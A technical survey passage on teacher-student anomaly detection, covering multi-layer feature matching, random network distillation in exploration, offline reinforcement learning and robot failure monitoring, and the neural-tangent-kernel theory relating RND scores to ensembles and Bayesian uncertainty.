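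Still, multiplying the maps has two advantages. It suppresses noise that appears in only one map. Wang and colleagues observe that maps from early layers outline defects precisely but tend to include background noise, while maps from later layers cover large anomalous regions. Multiplication also keeps the relative scale of the maps from affecting how pixels are ranked. If all values from one block were ten times larger, every product would be ten times larger and the order of the pixels would stay the same. A sum or maximum would depend mostly on that block unless the maps were first rescaled, for instance with the quantiles that Batzner and colleagues use.

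Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues test their rule against the alternatives. Cai and colleagues, who add the mismatches from different layers, also match three levels of a ResNet-18. Their mismatch combines the cosine with structural similarity, which compares the means, variances and covariance of the two networks' features in windows of 11 × 11 positions. They include structural similarity because the cosine compares each position separately. They also train with artificial defects, so their method doesn't learn from normal data alone. The student receives the damaged image and the teacher the clean one, and the student is trained to match the teacher only in the undamaged regions.

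With the rest of their detector switched off, Cai and colleagues' summed map had an image-level AUROC of 0.936 and an AU-PRO of 0.861. In their rerun of feature pyramid matching, the product reached 0.950 and 0.868. The product did slightly better, but the two methods also differ in their training, their measure of mismatch and how they score a whole image. Cai and colleagues average the 50 highest values of the map, while feature pyramid matching takes the single highest. The choice between adding and multiplying therefore rests mainly on argument rather than experiment.

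### Comparing networks just before they classify

Layers also matter when the teacher's task is recognition. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns every pixel in an image to a class, such as road or tree. It must choose a known class even for a kind of object absent from its training data, which is dangerous in a self-driving car. An obvious remedy is to look for pixels where the class prediction is uncertain, or where an image rebuilt from the predicted classes differs from the original.

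Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Discovery in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation Comparison Networks*, found that such methods flag ordinary segmentation errors as anomalies. At the threshold where SynthCP, a rebuilding method, catches 95% of anomalous pixels, it also flagged 85.2% of the normal pixels that the segmentation network had misclassified, many of them along the edges of objects. Their own detector, DiCNet, reduced this figure to 61.7% by removing the final classification step and comparing teacher and student on the features just before it.

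DiCNet uses a single level, so it has no maps to merge, but it does have to combine many channels, the separate components of each feature vector. After standardising each channel c, it takes the difference d_c between the two networks and computes

score = (1/C) Σ (d_c − μ_c)²,

where C is the number of channels and μ_c is the average difference that remains in channel c after training. Subtracting μ_c prevents a constant leftover error from counting as novelty. Plots of the scores show normal and anomalous pixels thoroughly mixed when C = 1, and mostly separate when C = 512.

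On StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes with 250 types of inserted object, DiCNet had a pixel-level AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.911 for the best earlier method. The area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.093 to 0.156. This is a large relative gain, but anomalous pixels are rare, and at 0.156 most alarms are still false at most thresholds. Zhou and colleagues also report that DiCNet fails on small or heavily hidden objects and raises false alarms on normal objects that rarely appear in training.

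Training length also mattered. With a ResNet-50 student, the AUROC fell from 0.924 after five passes over the data to 0.886 after 110, while a ResNet-34 student did best after 110. The unfamiliar objects appear only in the test images, so one cannot tell directly from the normal validation images when to stop training.

### Several layers in a language model

*Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applies layer-by-layer matching to language models. It starts from two imperfect detectors, both of which score a text by how poorly a language model predicts each successive token (a word or part of a word). One uses a pretrained model, which may have seen texts like the unfamiliar ones during its original training and so can predict them too well. The other uses a model trained from scratch on the familiar texts, which avoids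 this problem but has less general knowledge of language to distinguish kinds of text.

Wu and colleagues therefore fine-tune GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model, on the familiar texts and use it as the teacher. The student has the same architecture but starts from random weights and is trained only on the familiar texts. It learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Its layers 3 to 9 also learn to match the teacher's internal vectors. For each token, Wu and colleagues compare the student's vector with adjusted versions of the teacher's vectors from different layers and pull it towards the two closest, rather than pairing the layers in advance.

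The method uses the teacher only during training. The score is the student's own average prediction error on the text, not a discrepancy between the two models. The results therefore show what the matching contributes to training, but they don't directly measure how well the mismatch would work as a score. The table gives the results with film-review sentences as the familiar text. The last column is the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

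| Model | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, no student | 0.927 | 33.7% |
| Trained from scratch, no teacher | 0.966 | 18.0% |
| Student matching outputs only | 0.971 | 14.5% |
| Student matching outputs and inner layers | 0.980 | 9.5% |
| The same, but starting from GPT-2's weights | 0.941 | 31.7% |

Matching the inner layers produces about a third fewer false alarms than matching only the outputs. The student's starting weights matter more. A student that starts as a copy of pretrained GPT-2 loses nearly all of the advantage over the fine-tuned model, even though it matches the same layers on the same texts.

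## What changes when the reference network is random?

The teachers in the last two sections learned from large collections of photographs or text before any student copied them. Burda and colleagues' random network distillation (RND) skips this pretraining. Its teacher, called the target, keeps its random weights, and its student, called the predictor, learns to match the target in the same way as before.

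### Why predict random numbers?

Burda and colleagues wanted a reward for exploration. In some games a program must make hundreds of correct moves before it earns a point, so at first it can't learn from the score. They train it on r = e + i, where e is the game's own reward and i is a novelty bonus. In a game with few possible states, i could be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state. In a video game almost no screen occurs twice, so counting visits doesn't help. The predictor's error works as a soft count, because training on one screen also lowers the error on similar screens.

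The target's outputs don't have to mean anything for the prediction error to work as an out-of-distribution score. If a fixed formula assigned an arbitrary code to every screen, a network could learn to approximate the codes of screens like those it trained on, but it would have no basis for predicting the others. The error therefore depends on which inputs the predictor trained on, information that comes from the training data rather than the target. Burda and colleagues note that even the error in predicting a constant zero has served as an exploration bonus. An untrained network rarely outputs zero, and training moves its outputs toward zero mainly for inputs similar to the training data.

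The random target network must give different outputs for different inputs. Its frozen weights cannot adapt to the scale of the data, so badly scaled inputs can make its outputs almost constant. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each input dimension, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5.

Unlike a pretrained teacher, a random target may respond as strongly to a change in lighting as to a crack. Its score is therefore a cruder measure of novelty.

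### Coin tosses and television static

An older kind of exploration bonus rewards a program for its error in predicting the next state. Suppose that pressing a button makes the next screen show 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every press, so the program will learn to keep pressing the button. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which such a program gets stuck in front of a screen of static.

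In RND, the predictor is trained to match the target's output for a screen that has already appeared. If the screen shows the result of a coin flip, and the target outputs 0.3 for heads and −1.2 for tails, the predictor can learn both values, so the bonus fades with training.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the quantity to predict, a predictor that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first reflects novelty. Using a deterministic target that the predictor can represent removes the second and third causes, but training can still fail to find the best predictor.

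Static is harder to handle than a coin because its frames never repeat. A deterministic target gives every frame a correct output, but the predictor must still generalise from old frames to new ones. Until it does, the agent will keep receiving a bonus for static.

### The test on handwritten digits

To check that the error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on mixtures of MNIST zeros and one other digit, varying the other digit's share while keeping the total number of images fixed. The zeros stood for situations a program has met many times, and the other digit for rare ones. The error on new images of the other digit was lower for predictors trained on more examples of it.

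The experiment supports the claim that ordinary training does not produce a predictor that copies the target everywhere. But it compares average errors on one digit across different training sets, whereas a detector has to compare different kinds of input after a single round of training. Some kinds may be easier to predict than others, regardless of how unfamiliar they are.

The bonus worked well for exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, whereas earlier methods without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, still consider the bonus too imprecise, a weakness they call "bonus inconsistency". They distil a distribution of random networks instead of one and report better exploration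 than with plain RND.

### Foreign images with low scores

Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, trained RND on one collection of images and tested whether images from another got higher scores. They used CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), LSUN (photographs of scenes) and CelebA (faces) as normal data, and shrank all images to 32 × 32 pixels. The out-of-distribution images included SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the AUROC for plain RND and for the remedy described below.

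| Normal data | Foreign images | Plain RND | With blurred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.211 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.923 | 0.982 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.079 | 0.983 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.184 | 0.969 |
| LSUN | SVHN | 0.190 | 0.986 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 0.430 | 0.795 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.410 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 0.963 |

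An AUROC below 0.5 means that the foreign images usually score lower than the normal ones. This happened in six of these nine pairs, including every pair with house numbers. It also happened in two of the three other pairs Choi and Chung tested, which used CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10.

When the student is trained on CIFAR-10, a random TinyImageNet image scores higher than a random CIFAR-10 image 92% of the time. When the student is trained on TinyImageNet instead, the TinyImageNet image should score lower, but it still scores higher 82% of the time. Some property of the images therefore affects the score more than the choice of training dataset does.

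Choi and Chung suspect that a lack of fine detail lowers the score. They blurred images with the singular value decomposition, which writes each colour channel as a weighted sum of simple patterns. A 32 × 32 channel has at most 32 patterns, and removing the 28 with the smallest weights leaves a coarse version of the picture. RND trained only on sharp CIFAR-10 images, yet it gave the blurred test images lower scores than the sharp originals throughout training. Choi and Chung conclude that such detectors are vulnerable to images with a low effective rank, in which a few patterns account for most of the picture. Their conclusion fits the results for house numbers, but they don't derive it from how the networks work.

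Their remedy, SVD-RND, adds a second random target. The predictor f learns to match the first target g₀ on the original images and the second target g₁ on their blurred copies, by minimising

Σ ‖f(x) − g₀(x)‖² + Σ ‖f(x̃) − g₁(x̃)‖²,

where x runs over the originals and x̃ over the blurred copies. The score is still ‖f(x) − g₀(x)‖². On a blurred image, f now produces something close to g₁, which is unrelated to g₀, so the score is high. Unlike plain RND, this training raises the score of one artificial kind of abnormal input, and the hope is that real foreign images will resemble it.

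The gains in the table are large, but Choi and Chung chose the strength of the blur using examples of foreign images, which may not be available in practice. They also tested a version that needs no such examples and instead uses several blurred copies of each image, with strengths spaced evenly by effective rank. With four copies, the AUROC was 0.964 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 0.939 for TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10. With three copies, the TinyImageNet result dropped to 0.831, so the detector still depends on the number of copies, which is hard to choose in advance.

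The kind of blur matters too. Gaussian blur reached only 0.624 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. For faces against CIFAR-10, rotated copies worked slightly better than blurred ones (0.979 versus 0.963), and using both gave 0.996.

### A dispute over unfamiliar actions

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to control something, such as a simulated walking robot, from a fixed log of earlier attempts. It estimates each action's value, the total reward that should follow, and learns to choose actions with high estimates. These estimates can be far too high for actions that are missing from the log, and the program can't discover the mistake because it never gets to try those actions.

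Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed to turn the exploration bonus into a penalty. The value of a logged action is trained towards

r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)),

where r is the logged reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the program would now choose there, Q is the estimated value, b is the novelty score and γ is a discount factor for later rewards. Subtracting b from the logged reward instead would achieve little in practice, because logged actions are familiar and their scores are already close to zero.

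Rezaeifar and colleagues tested RND, an obvious candidate for b, on logged pairs of states and actions from a simulated two-legged walker. They replaced the logged actions with random ones, noisy versions of the originals, or actions shuffled among the states. RND gave the real and altered pairs similar scores, while an autoencoder's reconstruction error separated most of them. They concluded that RND was not discriminative enough and suggested that it suits images better than continuous control, because random convolutional networks are known to extract meaningful features from images. Their final method uses the autoencoder.

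In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023), Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test on the same walker data and got the opposite result. RND separated the logged actions from the altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks did. Nikulin and colleagues found that the predictor in the earlier team's public code had two fewer layers than its target. A predictor that is too small also makes errors on familiar inputs, which narrows the gap in error between familiar and unfamiliar ones. But the earlier paper did not list the settings behind its published figure, so they could not confirm that the smaller predictor caused the earlier result.

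The two teams agree that plain RND leads to poor control. When Nikulin and colleagues used it as the penalty, the resulting program did worse than CQL, an established method that doesn't use an ensemble. They suspected that the score correctly identified unfamiliar actions but gave the program too little guidance towards familiar ones. The program adjusts its choice of action in small steps, following the gradient of the score, and each step should lower the penalty. If the gradient is erratic, the program can get stuck at an unfamiliar action even though the familiar ones have the lowest scores.

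To test this, they removed the value estimates and trained the program only to lower the RND score while keeping some randomness in its actions, which should have taught it to imitate the log. When the target joined state and action into one input vector, the score stayed far above its level on logged actions, and the program's actions could drift further from the log. Two other ways of combining state and action in the target also failed.

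Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) solved the problem. The action passes through the target network, and the state rescales and shifts the resulting features h:

h′ = m(s) ⊙ h + c(s),

where ⊙ means multiplication component by component, and m and c are functions of the state. One state can thus amplify a feature of the action that another state suppresses. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the gradients with FiLM pointed smoothly towards the familiar actions from everywhere. With a joined input, they were noisy and pointed the right way only close by. A random target has no training to correct a poor design, so its architecture matters a great deal.

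With FiLM in the target, the method averaged 85.2 on 18 standard locomotion datasets, using a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert behaviour. CQL averaged 73.6, and ensemble methods scored between 84.4 and 85.7. On six harder maze datasets, the method with FiLM averaged 76.6, compared with 63.0 for the best method without an ensemble, but its results on one maze varied widely between training runs.

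The predictor's design also affected the result. In a preliminary comparison on six of the locomotion datasets, with the FiLM target unchanged, the average ranged from 67.3 to 99.9 depending on how the predictor combined state and action. Nikulin and colleagues chose the best design from this comparison and included the same six datasets in the final benchmark, so the 85.2 may be somewhat too high.

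### Warning that a robot is about to fail

More recently, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses RND in FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn from human demonstrations. FIPER trains only on successful runs, 50 per task in simulation and ten per task on real robots, because collecting examples of failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

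FIPER applies RND to the output of the robot controller's own image encoder, which turns camera images into a list of 64 to 512 numbers. The random target has four layers and the predictor has six. Römer and colleagues report that RND worked significantly worse on the raw images. They argue that the encoder, which is trained together with the rest of the controller, filters out visual details that don't matter for the task. FIPER therefore combines the two families by using a random target on top of trained features.

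A robot can often recover from a single strange observation, so FIPER sums the score over a window of recent steps. Römer and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, which can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate under certain conditions. The simplest form of the method takes the highest windowed score from each successful run. With 50 runs and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the fifth-highest of these values. No finite threshold can guarantee a rate below one in eleven if there are only ten runs.

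The guarantee also requires that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, and that the predictor was not trained on the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues used the same runs for training and calibration, and most of their tests involve changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size.

FIPER combines RND with a second signal, the uncertainty in the robot's planned movements. The controller generates movements partly at random, so FIPER samples at least 30 plans and uses entropy to measure how widely they scatter over small cells of space. The entropy is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups, such as half passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and high when they spread out in all directions. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals exceed their thresholds.

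The table compares RND alone with the full monitor. False alarms are the share of successful runs that the monitor flags.

| Task | RND: failures caught | RND: false alarms | FIPER: failures caught | FIPER: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 92% | 74% | 75% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 98% | 58% | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 80% | 69% | 98% | 56% |
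| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 77% | 33% | 100% | 30% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 98% | 39% | 100% | 7% |
| Mean | 89% | 55% | 92% | 35% |

Requiring a second signal can't catch more failures if everything else stays the same. FIPER catches more in three tasks because Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type separately for each method, using the best overall results on the test tasks. This makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. The real tasks also have only 20 test runs each, and ten of the pretzel runs succeeded, so one more false alarm there would raise the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points.

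On its own, RND flags more than half of the successful runs. Some of these alarms are unavoidable for a novelty score, because a robot can succeed with an unfamiliar block. But unfamiliar conditions don't account for all of them. In the task with the T-shaped object, about 60 of the 104 successful runs took place under familiar conditions. RND flagged about 71 successful runs, so even if it flagged all 44 under changed conditions, it also flagged at least 27 of the familiar ones. That is 45%, when the threshold was supposed to allow at most 10%. Training and calibrating on the same runs probably contributed by making the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues suggest that separate and larger calibration sets might help.

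The full monitor's results in the table rely on a threshold that changes during a run and carries no guarantee. This threshold assumes that successful runs follow a similar schedule, so a robot that grasps an object on its second attempt may set off an alarm just because it is late. A stricter threshold, of a type designed to limit false alarms, reduced the mean false-alarm rate from 35% to 16%. But the monitor then detected 72% of failures instead of about 91%, and its correct alarms came later, on average after 47% of the maximum run length instead of 30%.

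## Why should the mismatch grow away from the training data?

As the earlier cubic student example showed, many students can fit the normal data perfectly, including one that matches the reference everywhere. Whether the score rises on unfamiliar inputs depends on which of these students training produces.

Before training, a student with random weights disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere. A training step on one normal input reduces the disagreement there. It also changes the student's outputs on other inputs, a lot if the network processes them similarly and very little otherwise. Intuitively, then, an input unlike any of the training data should keep most of its initial mismatch, which is why its score is high.

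In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) express this intuition as exact formulas for RND in the limit where the hidden layers of both networks are infinitely wide.

### How training on one input affects another

Write f for the student, g for the target and ε(x) = f(x) − g(x) for the signed mismatch at input x. For now, let both networks have a single output, so that the score is ε(x)². Suppose that a small step of gradient descent, with step size η, reduces the loss ½ε(x′)² at a training input x′. The step changes the student's weights by −η ε(x′) ∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) lists how sensitive the output at x′ is to each weight. To a good approximation, the mismatch at any other input x then changes by

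−η Θ(x, x′) ε(x′), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when changing the same weights moves the outputs at x and x′ in the same direction, and zero when training on x′ has no effect on the output at x.

In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes as training moves them. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that both effects disappear as the width goes to infinity. Each weight then moves so little while the network fits the data that the sensitivities stay constant, and the sum over the random weights converges to a fixed value. Θ becomes a known function of the two inputs, determined only by the network's design.

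### What remains after training

Let X be the list of n training inputs, and ε(X) the column of their mismatches. If every step uses all the training inputs and the steps are infinitely small, these mismatches follow

dε(X)/dt = −Θ(X, X) ε(X),

where Θ(X, X) is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. As long as this matrix has an inverse, the mismatches shrink exponentially to zero. Adding up the changes that training causes at a new input x gives

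ε∞(x) = ε₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ε₀(X).

Here ε₀ is the mismatch before training, ε∞ is the mismatch after it, and Θ(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. The inverse corrects for overlap among the training inputs, so that ten nearly identical images don't count ten times.

The subtracted term predicts the initial mismatch at x by interpolating from the initial mismatches at the training inputs, and training removes exactly this part. At a training input the prediction is perfect, so the final mismatch is zero. If x resembles none of the training inputs, all the kernel values in Θ(x, X) are zero, so the prediction is also zero and the mismatch keeps its initial value.

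### One training point

Suppose that there is one training input x₁ and that the kernel between two inputs at distance d is k = exp(−d²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and fades quickly with distance. The equation reduces to

ε∞(x) = ε₀(x) − k ε₀(x₁).

Since both networks start with random weights, ε₀(x) and ε₀(x₁) are random too. Let each have variance 1, and let their covariance also be k. This assumes that the kernel describing how random networks' outputs vary together before training, the prior kernel, equals the tangent kernel. The variance of the final mismatch is then

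1 + k² − 2k·k = 1 − k² = 1 − exp(−d²).

| Distance from the training point | Kernel k | Variance relative to its initial value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The mismatch averages zero over random initializations, so its variance equals the expected score. At distance 2, training has removed only 2% of this variance.

A detector also has to give low scores to normal inputs it has never seen. Suppose there are two training points, at 0 and 1. At 0.5, between them, the relative variance is 0.03. At 1.5, which is just as far from the nearest training point but outside the pair, it is 0.15. The score therefore depends on how well the training points jointly surround an input, as well as on the distance to the nearest one.

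### The link to deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starts, and their disagreement on an input measures uncertainty. RND trains only one student, but the equation shows that its score gives the same information.

Let h be a member of the ensemble, and Y the list of answers that it learns for the inputs X. By the same derivation as before, the trained member is

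h∞(x) = h₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (h₀(X) − Y).

Subtracting one trained ensemble member from another cancels Y. This leaves the equation for the RND mismatch, with the initial difference between the two members in place of the initial difference between student and target. If all the networks have the same architecture, both initial differences are between two independent random networks, so the RND mismatch has the same distribution as the difference between two trained ensemble members.

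If V(x) is the variance of a trained member's output at x, the difference between two independent members has variance 2V(x). Averaged over random starts, then,

½ E[ε∞(x)²] = V(x).

Zanger and colleagues include the factor of one half in their Theorem 3.4 but omit it from their Corollary 3.2, although the corollary's proof sketch divides by two. The factor doesn't change how the score ranks inputs, and it matters only for reading the score as a variance in the units of the output.

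V(x) does not depend on the answers Y, so it would be the same if the ensemble had been learning any other task on the same inputs. This fits Burda and colleagues' argument that the target's outputs need no meaning. Zanger's dissertation, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also uses the kernel to train a single network that predicts the ensemble variance directly.

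### Why one output is unreliable

V(x) is an average over many random starts, but a detector usually has just one student and one target. With a single output, the final mismatch at x is one draw from a Gaussian centred on zero. About 8% of such draws fall within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, which makes the squared score less than a hundredth of its expected value, even for an input far from the training data.

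If the mismatch is positive at one input and negative at another, it must pass through zero somewhere on any path between them. A single output therefore misses some unfamiliar inputs, and scoring them again doesn't help because both networks are fixed after training.

The remedy is to give both networks several outputs, or heads, and average the squared mismatches. In the infinite-width limit, the heads' errors are independent even though the heads share all their hidden layers. Zanger and colleagues prove that half the average squared mismatch of K heads has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 ensemble members. The ensemble needs the extra member because its variance is computed around an average estimated from the same members. The case K = 1 is easy to check, since the sample variance of two numbers is half their squared difference.

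The table shows how quickly adding heads helps. For the earlier example with one training point, the last column gives the probability that an input at distance 2 scores lower than one at distance 0.5, assuming their mismatches are independent.

| Heads | Equivalent ensemble | Standard deviation of the score, relative to its mean | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 members | 141% | 28% |
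| 10 | 11 members | 45% | 1.4% |
| 512 | 513 members | 6% | close to 0 |

Extra heads take little compute because they add only weights in the last layer, while each extra ensemble member is a whole network. Extra heads reduce the scatter of the score but do not change its expected value, so they can't help where V(x) is small.

### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and updates it with the observed data. The spread of the updated distribution, the posterior, measures the remaining uncertainty. For a Gaussian prior with kernel Θ and data without noise, the posterior variance at x is

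Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x).

In the example with one training point, this equals 1 − k², the variance already calculated. The match depends on the prior kernel and the tangent kernel being equal. In a real network they differ, so neither an ordinary ensemble nor ordinary RND gives an exact Bayesian posterior.

The gap between the kernels has a simple source. A network's output is a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer. The part of Θ that comes from the weights of this sum equals the prior kernel, κ. The rest of Θ comes from the weights in earlier layers. Zanger and colleagues therefore build a target that supplies the missing part:

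g̃(x) = ∇f₀(x) · ψ.

Here ∇f₀(x) contains the derivatives of the untrained student's output with respect to its weights, and ψ contains a newly drawn random number for each weight, except those in the last layer, which get zeros. This target's outputs have kernel Θ − κ. The student's random initialization contributes κ, so the initial mismatch has kernel Θ. After training, the mismatch's variance is exactly the posterior variance, with no factor of one half. The construction adapts one that Bobby He and colleagues introduced for ensembles in 2020.

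Each head's signed mismatch is then a random draw from the posterior, centred on zero. Adding it to a separate estimate of the average prediction gives one plausible function that fits the data, and K heads give up to K independent such functions. An anomaly detector needs only the squared size of the mismatch, and the proof does not imply that the modified target would detect anomalies better than an ordinary one.

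### The numerical check

Zanger and colleagues tested both equivalences on a small problem with ten training points and 5,000 test points, each with three numbers. They trained an ensemble of 512 two-layer networks on a synthetic function of these numbers and compared its variance at every test point with the score of one RND model with 512 heads. They did the same for the Bayesian versions. In both cases, the average squared difference between the two quantities fell sharply as the networks became wider, including at widths used in practice. Some difference has to remain, because each estimate from 512 networks or heads still has about 6% random scatter.

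The experiment checks the mathematics under conditions close to its assumptions. Its training and test points came from the same Gaussian distribution, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The inputs also had only three dimensions, far fewer than an image has.

### A guarantee that doesn't need wide networks

Working from weaker assumptions, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues proved earlier, in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (2020), that uncertainty estimates from students trained on random targets are conservative, meaning they never underestimate the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm.

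The basic argument is short. Suppose that the target is a random draw from the Bayesian algorithm's prior, and that the student learns about it only through its outputs on the training inputs. Given those outputs, the best possible guess for g(x), in terms of squared error, is the posterior mean m(x), and its expected squared error is the posterior variance. For any student f,

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = posterior variance + (f(x) − m(x))²,

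where the average runs over all targets that agree with the training outputs. The last term can't be negative, so the expected score is never below the posterior variance. This holds for a student of any width and for any optimiser, even one that stops early.

In the example with one training point, the expected score is exactly twice the posterior variance. The target's random weights and the student's random initialization each contribute half of that score.

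A conservative score isn't necessarily useful. An untrained student would satisfy the inequality but also give high scores to normal inputs. Ciosek and colleagues therefore also show that the estimates converge to zero as the amount of data grows, provided the student fits the targets and doesn't swing wildly between the training points.

The inequality also has two limitations for detection. It applies to an average over targets, so a single head can still give an unfamiliar input a score near zero. And it is weak where the posterior variance is small, which may be the case far from the data.

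### When distance doesn't help

The kernel exp(−d²/2) fades with distance in every direction, but many networks have kernels that don't. One example is a network without bias terms whose units are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If student and target agree on an input x₁, they therefore also agree on 3x₁ and 100x₁, so the score is zero at inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, whatever the networks' width. Adding bias terms breaks this exact relation, but the kernel still doesn't fade with distance.

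D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, found that a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty need not grow away from the training data. They computed exact posteriors for infinitely wide networks on simple two-dimensional data. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs, uncertainty was low near the data and high elsewhere. With kernels from common architectures, uncertainty didn't follow this pattern, and sampled posteriors of finite networks behaved similarly. Some designs, such as networks with cosine activations, come closer to the exp(−d²/2) kernel.

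D'Angelo and Henning also give an example without networks. Suppose that only two functions are possible and that they differ at every input. A single noise-free observation then shows which one is correct, and no uncertainty remains, however far an input is from the data. High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the prior, and Bayesian inference does not guarantee it. They further argue that good generalisation conflicts with high uncertainty away from the data, because an assumption that helps a network predict new inputs usually also applies to inputs unlike the training data.

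Even where the mismatch returns to its initial size, that initial size varies between inputs. In the network without bias terms, the initial mismatch is proportional to the input's length, so a faint image starts with a smaller mismatch than a high-contrast one. A faint foreign image could therefore score lower than a high-contrast normal image that the student has not fully learned. This might contribute to the low scores Choi and Chung found for house numbers, although their explanation concerns fine detail rather than contrast.

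### What changes in practical networks

A network of practical width learns features, so its kernel changes during training. Zanger and colleagues cite studies in which infinite-width predictions stayed accurate for sufficiently wide modern networks, but they consider the behaviour of RND with learned features an open question. A student that learns to ignore differences that don't matter among normal inputs may generalise better to new normal examples, but it may also miss an anomaly that shows up only in those differences. Heads that share learned features may also make related errors, in which case 512 heads would be equivalent to fewer than 513 ensemble members.

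Early stopping is easier to include, because the equation has a version for any training time. In the example with one training point, suppose training stops when the mismatch there has fallen to 37% of its initial size. The relative variance is then 0.14 at the training point instead of zero, 0.33 at distance 0.5 and still 0.98 at distance 2. Stopping early thus raises normal scores, which brings them closer to anomalous ones.

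With more data, some errors take much longer to disappear than others. For example, if two training points are half a unit apart, their kernel value is 0.88. The part of the mismatch that they share shrinks at a rate of 1.88, while the difference between their mismatches shrinks at a rate of 0.12, about 16 times more slowly. If training stops early, the student may have learned what normal inputs have in common but not the small variations among them. The remaining errors would then raise scores on good products.

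The theory also assumes a fixed dataset and training steps that use all of it, but a program that explores a game keeps collecting new data, and practical training uses small random batches. The exact match with an ensemble also requires the student and target to have the same architecture. In the robot monitor FIPER, the student is deeper than the target. The equation for the mismatch still applies at infinite width, but the mismatch no longer corresponds to the variance of a single kind of ensemble.

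### What the equation implies for pretrained teachers

The results above concern random targets. Most detectors for image inspection use a pretrained teacher, which Zanger and colleagues do not analyse. What follows is inferred from their equation, but they do not prove it.

The derivation of ε∞ never uses the fact that the target is random, so it also holds for a very wide student of a fixed teacher g. But averaging over random targets no longer makes sense, because there is only one teacher. Averaging over the student's random starts alone gives

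E[ε∞(x)²] = V(x) + r(x)², where r(x) = g(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ g(X).

V(x) is again the ensemble variance, which comes entirely from the student's random initialization. The residual r(x) is the part of the teacher's output that the student's kernel cannot interpolate from the training data. If the target were random, r(x)² would also average V(x), giving the total of 2V(x) found earlier. But for a fixed teacher, r(x) can be close to zero anywhere, including far from the data.

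If the teacher outputs 1 at the training point in the earlier one-point example, the kernel predicts exp(−d²/2) at distance d. The table gives r² for a teacher that always outputs 1 and for one whose output happens to fade exactly as the kernel predicts.

| Distance | Kernel's prediction | r² for the constant teacher | r² for the fading teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0 |
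| 2 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0 |

Both teachers give the student the same training signal, but only the constant teacher adds to the mismatch at distance 2. With the fading teacher, the score there comes entirely from V(x), which may be tiny if the student's initial outputs are small compared with the teacher's.

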